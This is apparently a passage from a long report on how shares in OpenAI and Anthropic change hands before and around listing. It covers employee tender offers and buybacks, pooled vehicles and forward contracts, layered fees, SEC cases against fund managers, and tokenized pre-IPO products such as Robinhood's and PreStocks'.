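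Gilbert (2025) dates the SoftBank purchase to November 2024 and puts it at $1.5 billion. Fortune's figure of $1.6 billion is the amount SoftBank had agreed to spend before staff decided whether to sell.

In October 2025, OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. The buyers included Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, the American fund manager T. Rowe Price and MGX, a state-backed investment company from Abu Dhabi, according to an anonymous source cited in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025). SoftBank and T. Rowe Price declined to comment. MGX's spokesperson said the firm was pleased to be "a core partner to OpenAI", which nearly confirms that it took part.

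Some reports put this sale in the wrong year. 李 dates it to October 2024, but Ghaffary's article reporting its completion appeared on 2 October 2025. The sale is easy to confuse with OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, which was also for $6.6 billion.

OpenAI authorized sales of up to $10.3 billion in the 2025 offer, but staff sold only about two-thirds of that. Ghaffary's source suggested this might show their confidence in the company. The source was close to the deal and so had reason to favor that explanation. Taxes and the individual cap may also have limited sales.

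The proceeds were very unequal. More than 600 people sold shares, and about 75 of them reached the cap of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 people received about $2.25 billion, a third of the $6.6 billion total. The Decoder reports that OpenAI tripled the cap from $10 million because investors asked, while Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day* reports that the old limit had frustrated top researchers. Both outlets rely on the Wall Street Journal, and both reasons may be true.

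OpenAI itself bought the roughly $7 billion of shares that staff sold in August 2026, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Wilson had reported in June that OpenAI was planning a tender at a $730 billion valuation. The eventual $852 billion valuation reflects the same share price, because it includes the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in the round described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

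CTech suggested that OpenAI's $7 billion buyback of employee shares might show the company was in no hurry to go public, whereas 金融界's *OpenAI完成70亿美元员工股票回购，8520亿美元估值为IPO铺路* (2026) described the buyback as preparation for an IPO. OpenAI was still private four months later, which fits CTech's interpretation somewhat better.

### What Anthropic's staff have sold

Anthropic held its first employee sale in 2025 and bought the shares itself. Current and former employees with at least two years of service could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Anthropic paid the same price as in its March funding round, which had valued it at $61.5 billion, and spent several hundred million dollars in total. That was a lot for Anthropic at the time. It was still losing money and had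 annualized revenue of $1.4 billion, according to McKay's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*.

For the second sale, in early 2026, Anthropic brought in outside investors. They were ready to spend $5 billion to $6 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*, but staff sold less than that. Neither the final amount nor a full list of buyers is public. Wilson relays an estimate that employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had together sold about $14 billion in shares by June. If OpenAI's employees received more than $9 billion of that, Anthropic's 2026 sale probably came to less than $5 billion.

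Drecksler and 金融界 both suggest that employees held back because they expected an IPO. Anthropic had set the tender price in February, and by the time the sale closed in April, trades elsewhere implied a valuation of about $1 trillion, according to figures Dina cites. Most employees could not have sold at that valuation, but the tender price was less than 40% of it, so employees who didn't need the money also had good reason to wait.

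Employees who kept their shares did better, at least on paper, than those who sold. The November IPO price was probably more than three times what employees had received per share in the spring, after allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued in the meantime. An employee who sold the full $2 million in 2025 gave up shares that would have been worth well over $20 million.

The IPO itself gave staff little chance to sell. Underwriters bought another 147 million shares after the initial 980 million, but the company supplied all of the extra shares, according to Anthropic (2026). Existing holders therefore sold only about 2% of the 1.127 billion shares in the offering. Earlier holders also commonly face a lock-up, a period after the listing when they may not sell. An employee who turned down the tender to wait for the IPO was therefore likely to have to wait past the listing date to sell.

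These are the best-documented sales at the two labs:

| Sale | Amount | Valuation or price | Buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $1.5–1.6 billion | $210 a share | SoftBank |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price and possibly others |
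| Anthropic, early 2026 | Less than investors' $5–6 billion | $350 billion pre-money | Outside investors |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |

### Outside buyers or a buyback?

A tender offer to outside buyers lets a company choose its new owners. OpenAI could have kept MGX out of the October 2025 sale by leaving it off the list of buyers, without amending its bylaws or rejecting a deal an employee had already made, but it let MGX in. A company may use this control to admit a foreign state's fund, particularly one that has invested before and may do so again.

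Buyers acquire small stakes in these sales. The whole October sale covered about 1.3% of OpenAI, divided among at least five buyers. But the total grows with each sale, and some buyers, such as SoftBank, have also invested heavily in funding rounds.

In a buyback, the company adds no new owners. If the lab in the earlier example had bought the 120,000 shares itself, 9.88 million would remain in other hands, and the fund with two million preferred shares would go from owning 20% to 20.24%. 金融界 interprets OpenAI's August purchase as a choice to keep ownership stable instead of bringing in new shareholders. But existing owners who don't sell remain, and their percentages rise. If MGX kept its shares, its percentage of OpenAI rose slightly.

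The difference also shrinks if the lab funds the buyback by selling new shares. Suppose it had raised the $6 million a month earlier by selling 120,000 new shares to a foreign investor at $50 each. After the buyback, there would again be 10 million shares, and the investor would own 1.2% of them, just as if it had bought them from staff, though its shares would probably be preferred. OpenAI's $7 billion buyback came five months after a round in which Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed a total of $110 billion. The buyback brought in no new shareholders, but OpenAI could afford it because of money from investors it had already chosen.

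A company also learns less about what its shares are worth when it buys them itself than when outsiders do. In October 2025, five outside investors were willing to pay a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. In August 2026, OpenAI bought the shares itself at the price from its March funding round, so the purchase does not show that an outsider would still have paid that price.

Buybacks are expensive for companies that spend heavily on computing, and Delaware law bars a corporation from buying its own shares if doing so would impair its capital. A lab that wants to let staff sell every year may therefore need outside buyers unless it can keep raising large sums.

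### Power over staff, and the 2024 dispute

Employees may have shares worth millions on paper but still need the company's permission to sell them. The company decides whether and when to hold a tender offer, and who can take part. Even a neutral rule, such as a two-year holding period, gives employees a reason not to leave or fall out with their employer before the next sale.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticizing the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left, declined to sign and believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth.

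Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company.

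A company can exclude former employees from its tender offers without cancelling their equity. They still own it but can't turn it into money. In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million each in at least two tender offers, while former employees could sell no more than $2 million. Later that month, CNBC reported that OpenAI had changed its policy and would give both groups the same access and limit.

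In the SoftBank sale six months later, former employees could sell up to $10 million of shares, the same maximum as current staff, as OpenAI had promised. But if the offer was oversubscribed, they were guaranteed only $2 million, the same figure as the old cap. Former employees could now sell more than $2 million if enough colleagues kept their shares, but current employees still had an advantage worth up to $8 million each.

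Employees have some power over these rules. Rival labs compete hard for researchers, and Ghaffary describes Meta offering pay packages worth more than $100 million. A lab that never lets staff sell their shares may lose them to a company that pays in cash or listed stock. OpenAI tripled its cap, which suggests that senior researchers, at least, can get the rules changed. Former employees have much less leverage because the company no longer needs to persuade them to stay.

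### Selling to a single buyer

A shareholder can also ask the company to approve a sale to a particular buyer. This route suits early investors, who may want to sell more than a staff tender allows or may not qualify for one. The bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, which had invested early in Anthropic, sold its stake to several institutions in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

Smaller holders often sell through a broker or an online marketplace, such as Forge or Hiive. Anthropic later named both in a warning about unapproved sales. The broker finds a buyer, and the two sides agree on a number of shares and a price. The sale then goes through the company's usual consent and first-refusal process. If the company allows the sale, the buyer usually pays the broker a commission on top of the price.

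An approved sale of this kind gives the company about as much information as a tender offer, because it sees the buyer's name before deciding. The company has less control over the price, which the seller negotiates, and has to review each sale separately. A company with thousands of shareholders may prefer to refuse all such requests and hold an occasional tender offer instead.

Forge says it arranges trades in a private company's shares only with that company's explicit approval. The claim covers only deals that Forge handles. In the months before Anthropic's IPO, Forge told investors that Anthropic did not allow direct share transfers or investments through funds. Forge's page on Anthropic rated market activity as "medium" but gave no current price, as one would expect if many people wanted to trade but Anthropic approved no sales.

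If Anthropic was already refusing direct transfers in July 2026, ordinary approved sales can't explain the $1.2 trillion valuation brokers were reporting then. Any completed trades supporting that valuation were probably in funds that already held Anthropic shares, or in private contracts that were never recorded in the company's ledger.

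## How do pooled vehicles and forward contracts reach buyers the company never approved?

When a lab refuses to approve sales of its shares, investors can still trade things whose value depends on those shares. They can buy part of a pooled vehicle that owns some, or pay an employee for a forward contract, which is a promise to deliver shares after the company lists. In most of these deals the shares stay with a holder the company already recognizes, so nobody asks the company to change its ledger, and it may never hear of the new investor.

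Nobody knows how large this market is. *As SpaceX goes public, a $100 billion shadow market faces a reckoning* (Garfinkle, 2026) cites estimates that secondary sales of shares in American venture-backed companies totaled between $62.5 billion and $120.9 billion in 2025, and reports that a substantial portion of such sales go through SPVs. *Inside The Murky Market Selling Pre-IPO SpaceX And OpenAI Shares* (QOSHE, 2026), a copy of a Forbes article, reports an estimate by Sim Desai, who runs the marketplace Hiive, that SPVs hold "hundreds of billions" of dollars in private companies.

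### What passes to the buyer

The simplest SPV owns the shares itself. Ten people each put $5,000 into a new LLC, and its manager spends the $50,000 on the engineer's 1,000 shares at $50 each. The lab has to approve the sale and put the LLC in its ledger in place of the engineer. The LLC then gets the votes, any dividends and whatever information the lab sends its stockholders, and the manager decides what to do with them. The ten investors own units in the LLC. Each is entitled to a tenth of what the shares bring, after fees, but usually can't vote the shares, ask the lab for its accounts or make the manager sell.

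An SPV can also own part of another SPV. One of the ten investors might be a vehicle in which twenty people each invested $250. The lab's ledger still shows only the LLC. The twenty have a claim on their own vehicle, which has a claim on the LLC, which owns the shares. If the LLC's manager refuses to pay out, the twenty generally have to rely on their own vehicle's manager to sue, because they have no contract with the LLC.

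A forward contract needs no vehicle. The engineer takes $40,000 today and promises to hand over the 1,000 shares once the lab has listed and any lock-up has ended. Until then, as in the friend's side deal, the engineer keeps the voting rights and the buyer has only a promise. A venture fund that the lab approved years ago can sign the same kind of contract, and the buyer can be an SPV with its own investors. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* describes SPVs built on such agreements with authorized holders and calls them nearly impossible for companies to police.

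An investor in an ordinary venture fund can also sell its interest in the fund. The fund in the earlier example owns two million preferred shares, a fifth of the lab. A pension plan that supplied 1% of the fund's money could sell its interest to a wealthy family. The family would take over the plan's claim on the fund's profits and normally its duty to contribute more money when the manager calls for it. It would also get a share of everything else the fund owns. Fund agreements usually require the manager's consent to such a sale, but the lab is not a party to those agreements.

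| Deal | What the buyer gets | Who is in the lab's ledger afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An SPV buys shares and sells units in itself | A claim on the SPV | The SPV, as a new holder |
| An SPV buys units in another SPV | A claim on an entity that has a claim on the shareholder | The same holder as before |
| A shareholder sells forward | The shareholder's promise to deliver later | The same holder, until delivery |
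| A fund investor sells its interest | A claim on the fund and all its investments | The same fund as before |

Only an SPV that buys shares directly needs a new ledger entry, because in the other deals no shares change hands when the investors pay. A forward contract may lead to a transfer later, normally after the company has listed and its restrictions on private sales have lapsed. Glen Anderson, who runs the broker Rainmaker Securities, told Garfinkle that in SPVs "people are just trading units, not trading shares", and that this often doesn't require the company's approval.

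Anderson's "often" is important because a company can agree to an SPV's purchase on condition that the manager admits no further investors. A ban on transferring "any interest" in the stock may also cover some of these deals, although the law on that is unsettled.

For a board worried about influence, a change in an SPV's manager matters more than a change in its investors, because only the manager controls the SPV's shares in the lab. If someone bought the firm that manages the LLC, the new owner would decide how to vote the 1,000 shares and when to sell them, and the ledger would look the same.

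### What three layers cost

Each vehicle between the buyer and the shares usually charges fees. Managers commonly take a percentage of the money up front and then carry, a share of any profit. In a hypothetical case, a buyer puts $100,000 into vehicle A, which invests in vehicle B, which invests in vehicle C, which buys the shares. If each takes 5% of the money it receives, about $85,700 is left to buy shares.

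| Vehicle | Money received | 5% fee | Money invested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100,000 | $5,000 | $95,000 in B |
| B | $95,000 | $4,750 | $90,250 in C |
| C | $90,250 | $4,512.50 | $85,737.50 in shares |

The shares then double in value to $171,475, and C sells them. Each vehicle takes 20% carry on its gain over the capital contributed to it, then pays the remaining proceeds to the investor above it.

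| Vehicle | Proceeds | Capital contributed | Gain | 20% carry | Paid out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | $171,475 | $90,250 | $81,225 | $16,245 | $155,230 to B |
| B | $155,230 | $95,000 | $60,230 | $12,046 | $143,184 to A |
| A | $143,184 | $100,000 | $43,184 | $8,637 | $134,547 to the buyer |

The buyer receives about $134,500, while someone who had bought $100,000 of shares directly would have $200,000. The three managers collect about $51,200 of the difference, and the other $14,300 is growth the buyer missed because the upfront fees never went into shares. The buyer would have received $172,000 through a single vehicle on the same terms, and about $150,700 through two.

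The shares have to rise by about 21% before this buyer breaks even. If they fall by half, the managers earn no carry, but the buyer gets back about $42,900 rather than $50,000. Small differences in the contracts also change the payout. If the shares doubled and each vehicle measured its gain against the money it invested, rather than the larger sum its investors contributed, the buyer would get about $132,200.

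Some buyers of Anthropic exposure have faced worse terms. *Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares* (Garfinkle, 2026) cites an unnamed market insider who described several SPVs with more than four layers. The insider described total carry of more than 30%, a one-time charge of 20% and a further 2% a year. Over five years, the fixed charges alone would come to 30% of the investment. If the managers held this back at the start, $100,000 would buy $70,000 of shares. If the shares then doubled, 30% carry would leave the buyer with $128,000.

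Advertised fees can also understate what investors pay, because a manager can buy shares and sell them to the vehicle at a higher price. In April 2026, a Florida fund manager sued the sponsor of a SpaceX vehicle, alleging that it hid markups and carry of 17.5%, according to InvestmentNews' *Florida fund manager hits WCEP with fraud suit over SpaceX '0/0' pitch* (2026). The sponsor had advertised "0/0" terms, which normally mean no management fee and no carry.

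### Missing shares and void transfers

A buyer several layers up may be paying for shares that nobody in the chain owns. In December 2025, prosecutors indicted a New York investment manager who had allegedly raised millions of dollars by promising clients exposure to Anduril, a maker of military drones. The manager had no access to Anduril's stock, according to The Star's *SEC settles charges over SpaceX, Klarna, pre-IPO share fraud* (2026).

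The same shortage can arise without outright fabrication. Garfinkle found that different brokers repeatedly offer the same blocks of Anthropic shares. If two managers each collect money for the same block, at least one group of investors won't get all the shares it expected. Clara Vydyanath, a long-time private-market executive, told Garfinkle that she saw "not that much fraud, but a lot of misrepresentation" in the market. She was then helping to start a fund and had worked at Hiive, so she knows the business well but has an interest in its reputation.

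An invalid first transfer can leave investors in much the same position. If the engineer sold to vehicle C without the lab's consent and the sale was void, C owns no shares. B and A then have claims on a vehicle whose main asset is its right to a refund from the engineer. The buyer at the top could have flawless paperwork from A and no way of knowing that the first sale was void. In *SEC Focuses on Pre-IPO Secondaries Market with Two Back-to-Back Actions*, Shulga, Bobrow and Wilson advise investors to ask how many intermediaries the shares have passed through, what each one added to the price, and whether any transfer broke the company's restrictions.

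Investors are better placed if the company approved the bottom vehicle and objects only to the layers above it. The finance newsletter OnlyCFO describes SPVs that bought Anthropic shares from FTX's bankruptcy estate, apparently with Anthropic's approval, and then sold interests to families and small investors. OnlyCFO considers those later sales void under Anthropic's policy. Even if they are void, the SPVs still own the shares and will be paid when they sell them, though the investors above them might have to fight over who gets the money.

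### When a forward seller doesn't deliver

The more the shares rise, the more reason the seller has to break a forward contract. If the lab goes public and its shares reach $150, the engineer owes the buyer $150,000 of stock in return for the $40,000 paid years earlier. OnlyCFO warns that a seller in this position may declare the deal void, return the original payment and keep the gain, which here is $110,000. The seller can justify this by citing the company's resale ban, even though the seller broke that ban by signing the contract.

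The buyer can sue the engineer, but usually as an unsecured creditor, so if the engineer goes bankrupt, the buyer has to share whatever is left with the other unsecured creditors. The engineer may also have promised the same shares to someone else, and there is no register where a buyer could check for an earlier promise. A buyer could ask for a pledge of the shares as security, but that would often break the company's rules too.

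OnlyCFO expects most sellers to pay quietly once they have sold their shares, without the company learning of the contract or wanting to intervene. That seems plausible, because a seller who refuses risks a lawsuit and, in a small industry, a bad reputation. Anthropic, however, warned that a forward contract offered to the general public would likely be "an investment that may have no value".

Buyers may not know for some time which of them is right. Fortune (2026) reported on the day SpaceX listed that people who had bought its shares on the secondary market would find out whether their contracts were good only after the lock-up ended. Lock-ups often last about six months, so many people who bought Anthropic forwards may be waiting until well into 2027.

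### Two SEC cases against managers

A manager can also cheat investors when the shares exist. The SEC brought two cases of this kind in four days in August 2026.

The earlier case was against Adit Ventures Management, its chief executive and three affiliated firms. According to Shulga and colleagues, the SEC alleged that an affiliate bought an interest equivalent to about 13,100 SpaceX shares and sold it to a client fund a few weeks later for 19% more, keeping about $1 million. An adviser that sells its own property to a client must disclose the terms and get the client's consent to that particular deal. The SEC said Adit's affiliates never did. It also alleged that the defendants pledged their clients' assets to secure a $10 million credit line and used part of the money for their own obligations.

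One investment firm committed more than $15 million to an Adit special purpose vehicle (SPV), according to Dinsmore's *SEC Charges Adit Ventures Management, its CEO and Affiliated General Partners*. Adit's chief executive had told the firm that the SPV owned 32,000 shares of Klarna, a Swedish payments company. The SEC alleged that this statement was misleading. The defendants agreed to court orders against further violations without admitting or denying the allegations, and left the court to decide how much they must pay.

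The other case involved exposure to Anthropic. Andrew Spaventa and three companies he controlled raised more than $74 million from more than 800 mostly retail investors for eleven funds between late 2020 and mid-2025, according to the SEC's *Andrew Spaventa; The Spaventa Group LLC; TSG Capital Advisors LLC* (2026). The investments on offer included SpaceX, Anduril, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, according to Gerut's *Boiler room raised $74 million selling retirees SpaceX, Anduril, Anthropic, and Perplexity* (2026). More than 100 sales agents cold-called prospective investors, many of them retirees.

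The SEC alleges that the agents promised upfront fees of at most 12.5%, and sometimes none, but that Spaventa's companies bought the shares first and sold them to the funds at a higher price. Investors paid on average 46% more than he had. At that markup, $100,000 buys about $68,500 of shares, which have to rise by 46% before the investor breaks even. That is more than twice the rise needed in the hypothetical three-vehicle case. The markups came to about $23 million, of which the agents received more than $12 million and Spaventa about $4 million.

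These are allegations in a complaint, and the SEC also accuses Spaventa of misleading investors about what some funds already owned. But most of the $23 million came from the price of the shares, so an investor who checked only that the shares were real would have missed the problem.

Some managers in this market also face less supervision than they should. Advisers to venture capital funds can avoid full registration with the SEC if at least 80% of each fund's money goes into shares bought directly from companies. A fund that buys mainly from employees and earlier investors doesn't qualify. Adit nonetheless relied on this exemption for about eight years, according to Shulga and colleagues.

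### Vehicles the labs accepted

Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned the public about SPVs, but both have also taken investors' money or let investors buy shares through them.

In 2024, the venture firm Menlo Ventures led a $750 million funding round that valued Anthropic at $18.4 billion. About $500 million of it came through a pooled vehicle (an SPV), and the other $250 million came from Menlo's own fund and people at the firm, according to The Next Web's *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet* (2026). Even with the SPV, one Menlo partner called the investment a "bet-the-firm moment". Without it, Menlo would have needed much more money from its own fund.

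OpenAI's investors did the same on a smaller scale. When Thrive Capital led a purchase of OpenAI shares in early 2024, it also set up an SPV of less than $10 million so that investors in its funds could have a larger stake, according to The Information's *How Investors Are Using SPVs to Buy Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Two smaller firms, Soul Ventures and SparkLabs Global Ventures, used SPVs to buy shares in the sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. OpenAI acknowledged in its warning about unapproved sales that "not every offer of OpenAI equity (or exposure to it) is problematic", as quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Warns Against Investing in Its Stock*.

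These arrangements let a company negotiate with one manager rather than dozens of investors and add only one name to its ledger, which also helps it stay under the 2,000-holder reporting threshold. But if the company knows that people are holding shares through an entity mainly to get around the threshold, SEC rules require it to count the people behind the entity.

Anthropic's February 2026 ban on SPVs extended to offers to invest in its "past or future financing rounds", although Menlo had used one in 2024. The most likely reason it could impose the ban is that it no longer needed SPVs. A ban in 2024 might have lost it most of a funding round. In late April 2026, according to Garfinkle, it gave investors 48 hours to say how much they wanted to put into its next round. One insider counted $200 billion of demand from ten money managers alone. Such figures are rough and probably include the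 same money more than once, but Anthropic could clearly fill its rounds without pooled vehicles.

The ban does not seem to have removed the vehicles Anthropic had already admitted. Garfinkle wrote in May 2026 that it was "common knowledge" that Anthropic had SPVs on its cap table. In June, Menlo's stake was worth about $14 billion, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg.

### Buying into a fund that already holds shares

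Anthropic's refusal of new shareholders gave existing ones more power over who could invest. In September 2026, Vydyanath, by then a partner at Underline Capital, said Anthropic had "really tightened its process" for admitting people to its cap table. She told Garfinkle (2026), in *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million*, that fund managers already on it had built up holdings and were selling them in blocks of $20 million, $50 million or $100 million. Vydyanath did not say whether they were selling shares or interests in funds, but a manager who couldn't get Anthropic's consent to a new shareholder could still sell fund interests, in which case the manager, rather than Anthropic's board, chose the new investor.

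These managers could be selective. An investor with less than $25 million would struggle to buy into Anthropic, at valuations of $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion. For OpenAI, $500,000 to $1 million was probably enough. Christine Healey, who founded a brokerage, thought demand for Anthropic shares was three to five times supply. These estimates come from people who work in this market, so they may overstate how scarce the shares are.

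A fund manager can also transfer chosen stakes to a new fund, called a continuation fund, where new investors supply the money to buy them. The old fund's investors can take cash or exchange their interest for one in the new fund. This suits a venture fund that is nearing the end of its term while its best company is still private. In August 2026 the venture firm Lightspeed was seeking about $600 million for a continuation fund, according to *Lightspeed's continuation fund* (Dina, 2026).

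Lightspeed planned to move a stake in OpenAI from two older funds and a separate account into a new fund, where it would be the main asset. Coller Capital, a firm that specializes in buying fund interests, was the lead buyer. The plan also included a new commitment to Anthropic, rather than a stake the old funds already held. An investor who stayed in would therefore be putting money into a second lab at a much higher price than early investors had paid.

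Lightspeed is on both sides of the sale, because it sells on behalf of the old funds' investors and manages the vehicle that buys. Dina argues that Coller provides some discipline on price, because it has no reason to overpay. That protects the new investors. Those who take cash worry that the price is too low, and Coller has no reason to help them. Their main protection is that they can stay invested instead.

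OpenAI has partial control over a deal of this kind. If the shares pass from an old Lightspeed fund to a new one, the ledger has to change. OpenAI can then insist on approving the new fund, unless its agreement with Lightspeed allows transfers between related funds, as many such agreements do. Either way, Coller and the other new investors would not appear in the ledger.

Demand for fund interests was also strong in Asia. More than 90% of wealthy Asians' private investment in AI in 2025 went to American companies, according to PitchBook data cited by The Edge Singapore. In April 2026 the prices put off some of these investors, and one investment firm was looking at small Asian start-ups instead. By November, with Anthropic about to list, wealthy Asian investors were seeking indirect stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI through private secondary funds, according to Thailand Business News' *Anthropic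 IPO Sparks Asian Secondary-Market Rush* (2026).

A buyer in that position might sensibly pay more than the fund's stated value. Funds often value a private company at the price of its last funding round, which for Anthropic was $965 billion in May. A buyer who paid 30% above that would have bought in at a valuation of about $1.25 trillion, well below the IPO's $1.5 trillion, though fees would have reduced the difference. The buyer would also have depended on the fund's manager to sell, and the fund might have been subject to a lock-up. From 19 November, anyone with a brokerage account that could trade on Nasdaq could buy Anthropic shares and sell them the same day.

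## What does the buyer of a tokenized lab share own?

The fund managers who sold Anthropic exposure in September 2026 dealt in blocks of $20 million or more. Crypto platforms had been offering exposure to private companies from as little as $10, according to BeInCrypto's *What Are Pre-IPO Tokens?*. Their main product is a token, an entry on a blockchain, which is a record of balances that many computers keep jointly. Whoever controls the token can usually transfer it at any hour without asking a broker or the company. The token is not itself a share, and its holder's claim depends on the contract behind it.

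### What stands behind each product

Small investors have had four main ways to follow a private lab's value. The registered fund is the oldest and needs no blockchain.

| Product | Who owes the buyer what | If that party fails | Identity checks | Does a lab share have to move? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token backed by an SPV interest | The token's issuer owes a portion of what the SPV's holding brings | Buyers may rank as ordinary creditors, unless the terms reserve the holding for them | Often only for people who create or redeem tokens | Only if the SPV buys shares, not when tokens trade |
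| Token that is only a promise to pay | The issuer owes a sum tied to the lab's share price | Buyers are creditors of the issuer | A licensed broker checks its customers; other issuers vary | No |
| Perpetual future | Traders on the losing side owe the winners, out of deposits at the exchange | Buyers may lose their deposits | Some exchanges ask only for a crypto wallet | No |
| Registered fund | The fund owes each holder a proportional part of all its assets | If the manager fails, the fund still has its assets | Brokers check their customers | Yes, unless the fund buys an interest in a vehicle that already holds shares |

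Suppose the friend from the earlier example buys $1,000 of SPV-backed tokens when the lab's shares cost $50. The SPV should then hold 20 shares, or a contract for 20 shares. If the friend sells the tokens to a neighbor, neither the SPV's holding nor the lab's ledger changes. An issuer that only promises to pay doesn't need an SPV. If the share price doubles, it owes the friend $2,000, whether or not it bought anything to cover the debt.

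The buyer's contract is with the token's issuer, which may be an unfamiliar company. Ondo, a firm that sells tokens linked to American stocks, issues them through a company in the British Virgin Islands, according to Ondo Global Markets' *Base Prospectus* (2025). A buyer with a complaint would have to take it first to that company, not to the one whose stock the token follows.

A perpetual future is a bet on a price, with no expiry date. On Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange, traders could bet up to three times their deposit on Anthropic's estimated valuation, according to Datawallet's *How to Trade Tokenized Anthropic Futures (Pre-IPO)*. If a trader deposits $1,000 and bets $3,000 on a rise, a one-third fall in the price wipes out the deposit, though the exchange will normally close the position before then. Exchanges keep such contracts near a reference price through regular payments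 between traders. When the contract trades above the reference price, those betting on a rise pay those betting on a fall. The reference for a listed stock is its price on the stock exchange, but a private lab has no such price, so a data feed supplies an estimate.

Even the number of shares may be a guess. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, based its Anthropic contract on an assumed one billion shares. In November 2026 it was preparing to use about 13.1 billion instead, a figure from Anthropic's latest filing, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Plans 13.12 Billion-Share Reference for Anthropic Contract* (2026). At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, one unit would cost $1,500 on the old basis and about $114 on the new one. Comparing the old unit price with the $83 IPO price would have badly misled a trader.

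A registered fund is a more conventional investment. In the United States it must publish its holdings and accounts, and keep its assets separate from its manager's. ARK Venture Fund, which has held stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, offers to buy back a limited portion of its own shares each quarter. Destiny Tech100, which also holds private technology companies, trades on the New York Stock Exchange. The drawback is that only part of the buyer's money is invested in the lab. If that part is 5%, a $1,000 investment buys only $50 of exposure to it. A listed fund's price can also rise far above the value of its assets. Destiny's shares traded at many times the value of its holdings within weeks of its 2024 listing.

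### Robinhood's "OpenAI tokens"

At the end of June 2025, Robinhood, an American brokerage app, began offering customers in the European Union blockchain tokens tied to about 200 American stocks and funds. It also gave away tokens tied to private companies, including OpenAI and SpaceX. OpenAI soon responded on X that the tokens "are not OpenAI equity," according to CoinDesk's *OpenAI Warns That Tokenized Equity Sale on Robinhood Is Unauthorized*. OpenAI added that it had not partnered with Robinhood or approved any transfer of its equity.

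Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said the tokens were derivatives that gave retail investors exposure, according to The Block's *Robinhood engages with regulators over tokenized equities* (2025). Robinhood did not claim that customers were getting shares. LRT's *Lithuania's crypto wild west is over* reported that the company said its own stake in an SPV made the tokens possible.

Both companies could have been telling the truth, because if an SPV already held OpenAI equity, Robinhood could buy an interest in the SPV and issue tokens against it without any change in OpenAI's records. OpenAI could still object because its rules cover indirect transfers, but it is unsettled whether such a rule can undo a deal between outsiders. Robinhood owned the stake in the SPV, so its customers apparently had a claim on Robinhood rather than on the SPV or OpenAI. If Robinhood's European business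 had failed, they would probably have been among its creditors.

The Bank of Lithuania supervises Robinhood in the EU. In early July it asked the company to explain how the OpenAI and SpaceX tokens worked so that it could "assess the legality and compliance of these specific instruments", according to PYMNTS's *EU Questions Robinhood About OpenAI and SpaceX Stock Tokens*. Tenev told Bloomberg that the regulator had "some questions" and that the tokens would withstand the highest scrutiny, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood Discussing Tokenized Equities With Regulators* (2025). Customers could not yet trade the private-company tokens, CryptoRank reported, so anyone worried by the dispute could not sell.

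The Bank of Lithuania does not appear to have announced a finding since. OpenAI went further on 16 July, when its general warning about unauthorized deals covered tokens tied to its equity or to an SPV that holds that equity. OpenAI warned that a sale evading its restrictions would "carry no economic value" for the buyer.

In 2018 Robinhood was itself among several private companies whose shares Swarm, a blockchain start-up, announced in tokenized form. CoinDesk reported that many of the companies objected, while Swarm insisted that everything came from approved secondary sales. In 2025 Rob Hadick, a partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, expected the tension to lead more private companies to cancel equity sales for people who broke their shareholder agreements.

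### PreStocks' marketing and its terms

In August 2025, PreStocks, a Singapore-based start-up, began selling tokens tied to Anthropic, OpenAI and other private companies. The tokens run on the Solana blockchain, and buyers could get them through Jupiter, a popular Solana trading service, according to Omelchenko in *Jupiter's Pre-IPO Token Launch Raises Questions Over Real Ownership*.

The marketing made the tokens sound close to shares. A sponsored article, blocmates' *PreStocks* (2025), described each token as "100% backed by a real slice of equity" in SPVs that own shares. It also advertised round-the-clock trading, a minimum purchase of one cent, no management fee and outside reports to verify the backing.

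The terms of service give buyers no equity or shareholder rights in the company, only economic exposure tied to PreStocks' reserves, and do not specify the exact structure behind the Anthropic token, according to *Anthropic Warns Tokenized Stocks Are Void amid Booming Trade in Pre-IPO Tokens*. Some promoters disclosed part of this. Bleap, an app that resold the tokens, told customers in its *PreStocks FAQs* that they would get no ownership, votes or dividends.

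Sources also describe the tokens' backing differently, and the difference could determine whether the tokens are worth anything. DefiLlama's *Anthropic PreStocks* lists the issuer as Pre IPO Tokens Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company, and the backing as "share-purchase agreements" in SPVs. Sacra, a research firm, describes the vehicles as holding "direct or indirect exposure". A share-purchase agreement may be a forward contract, and an indirect holding may be units in someone else's SPV, so token buyers could face the risks of either.

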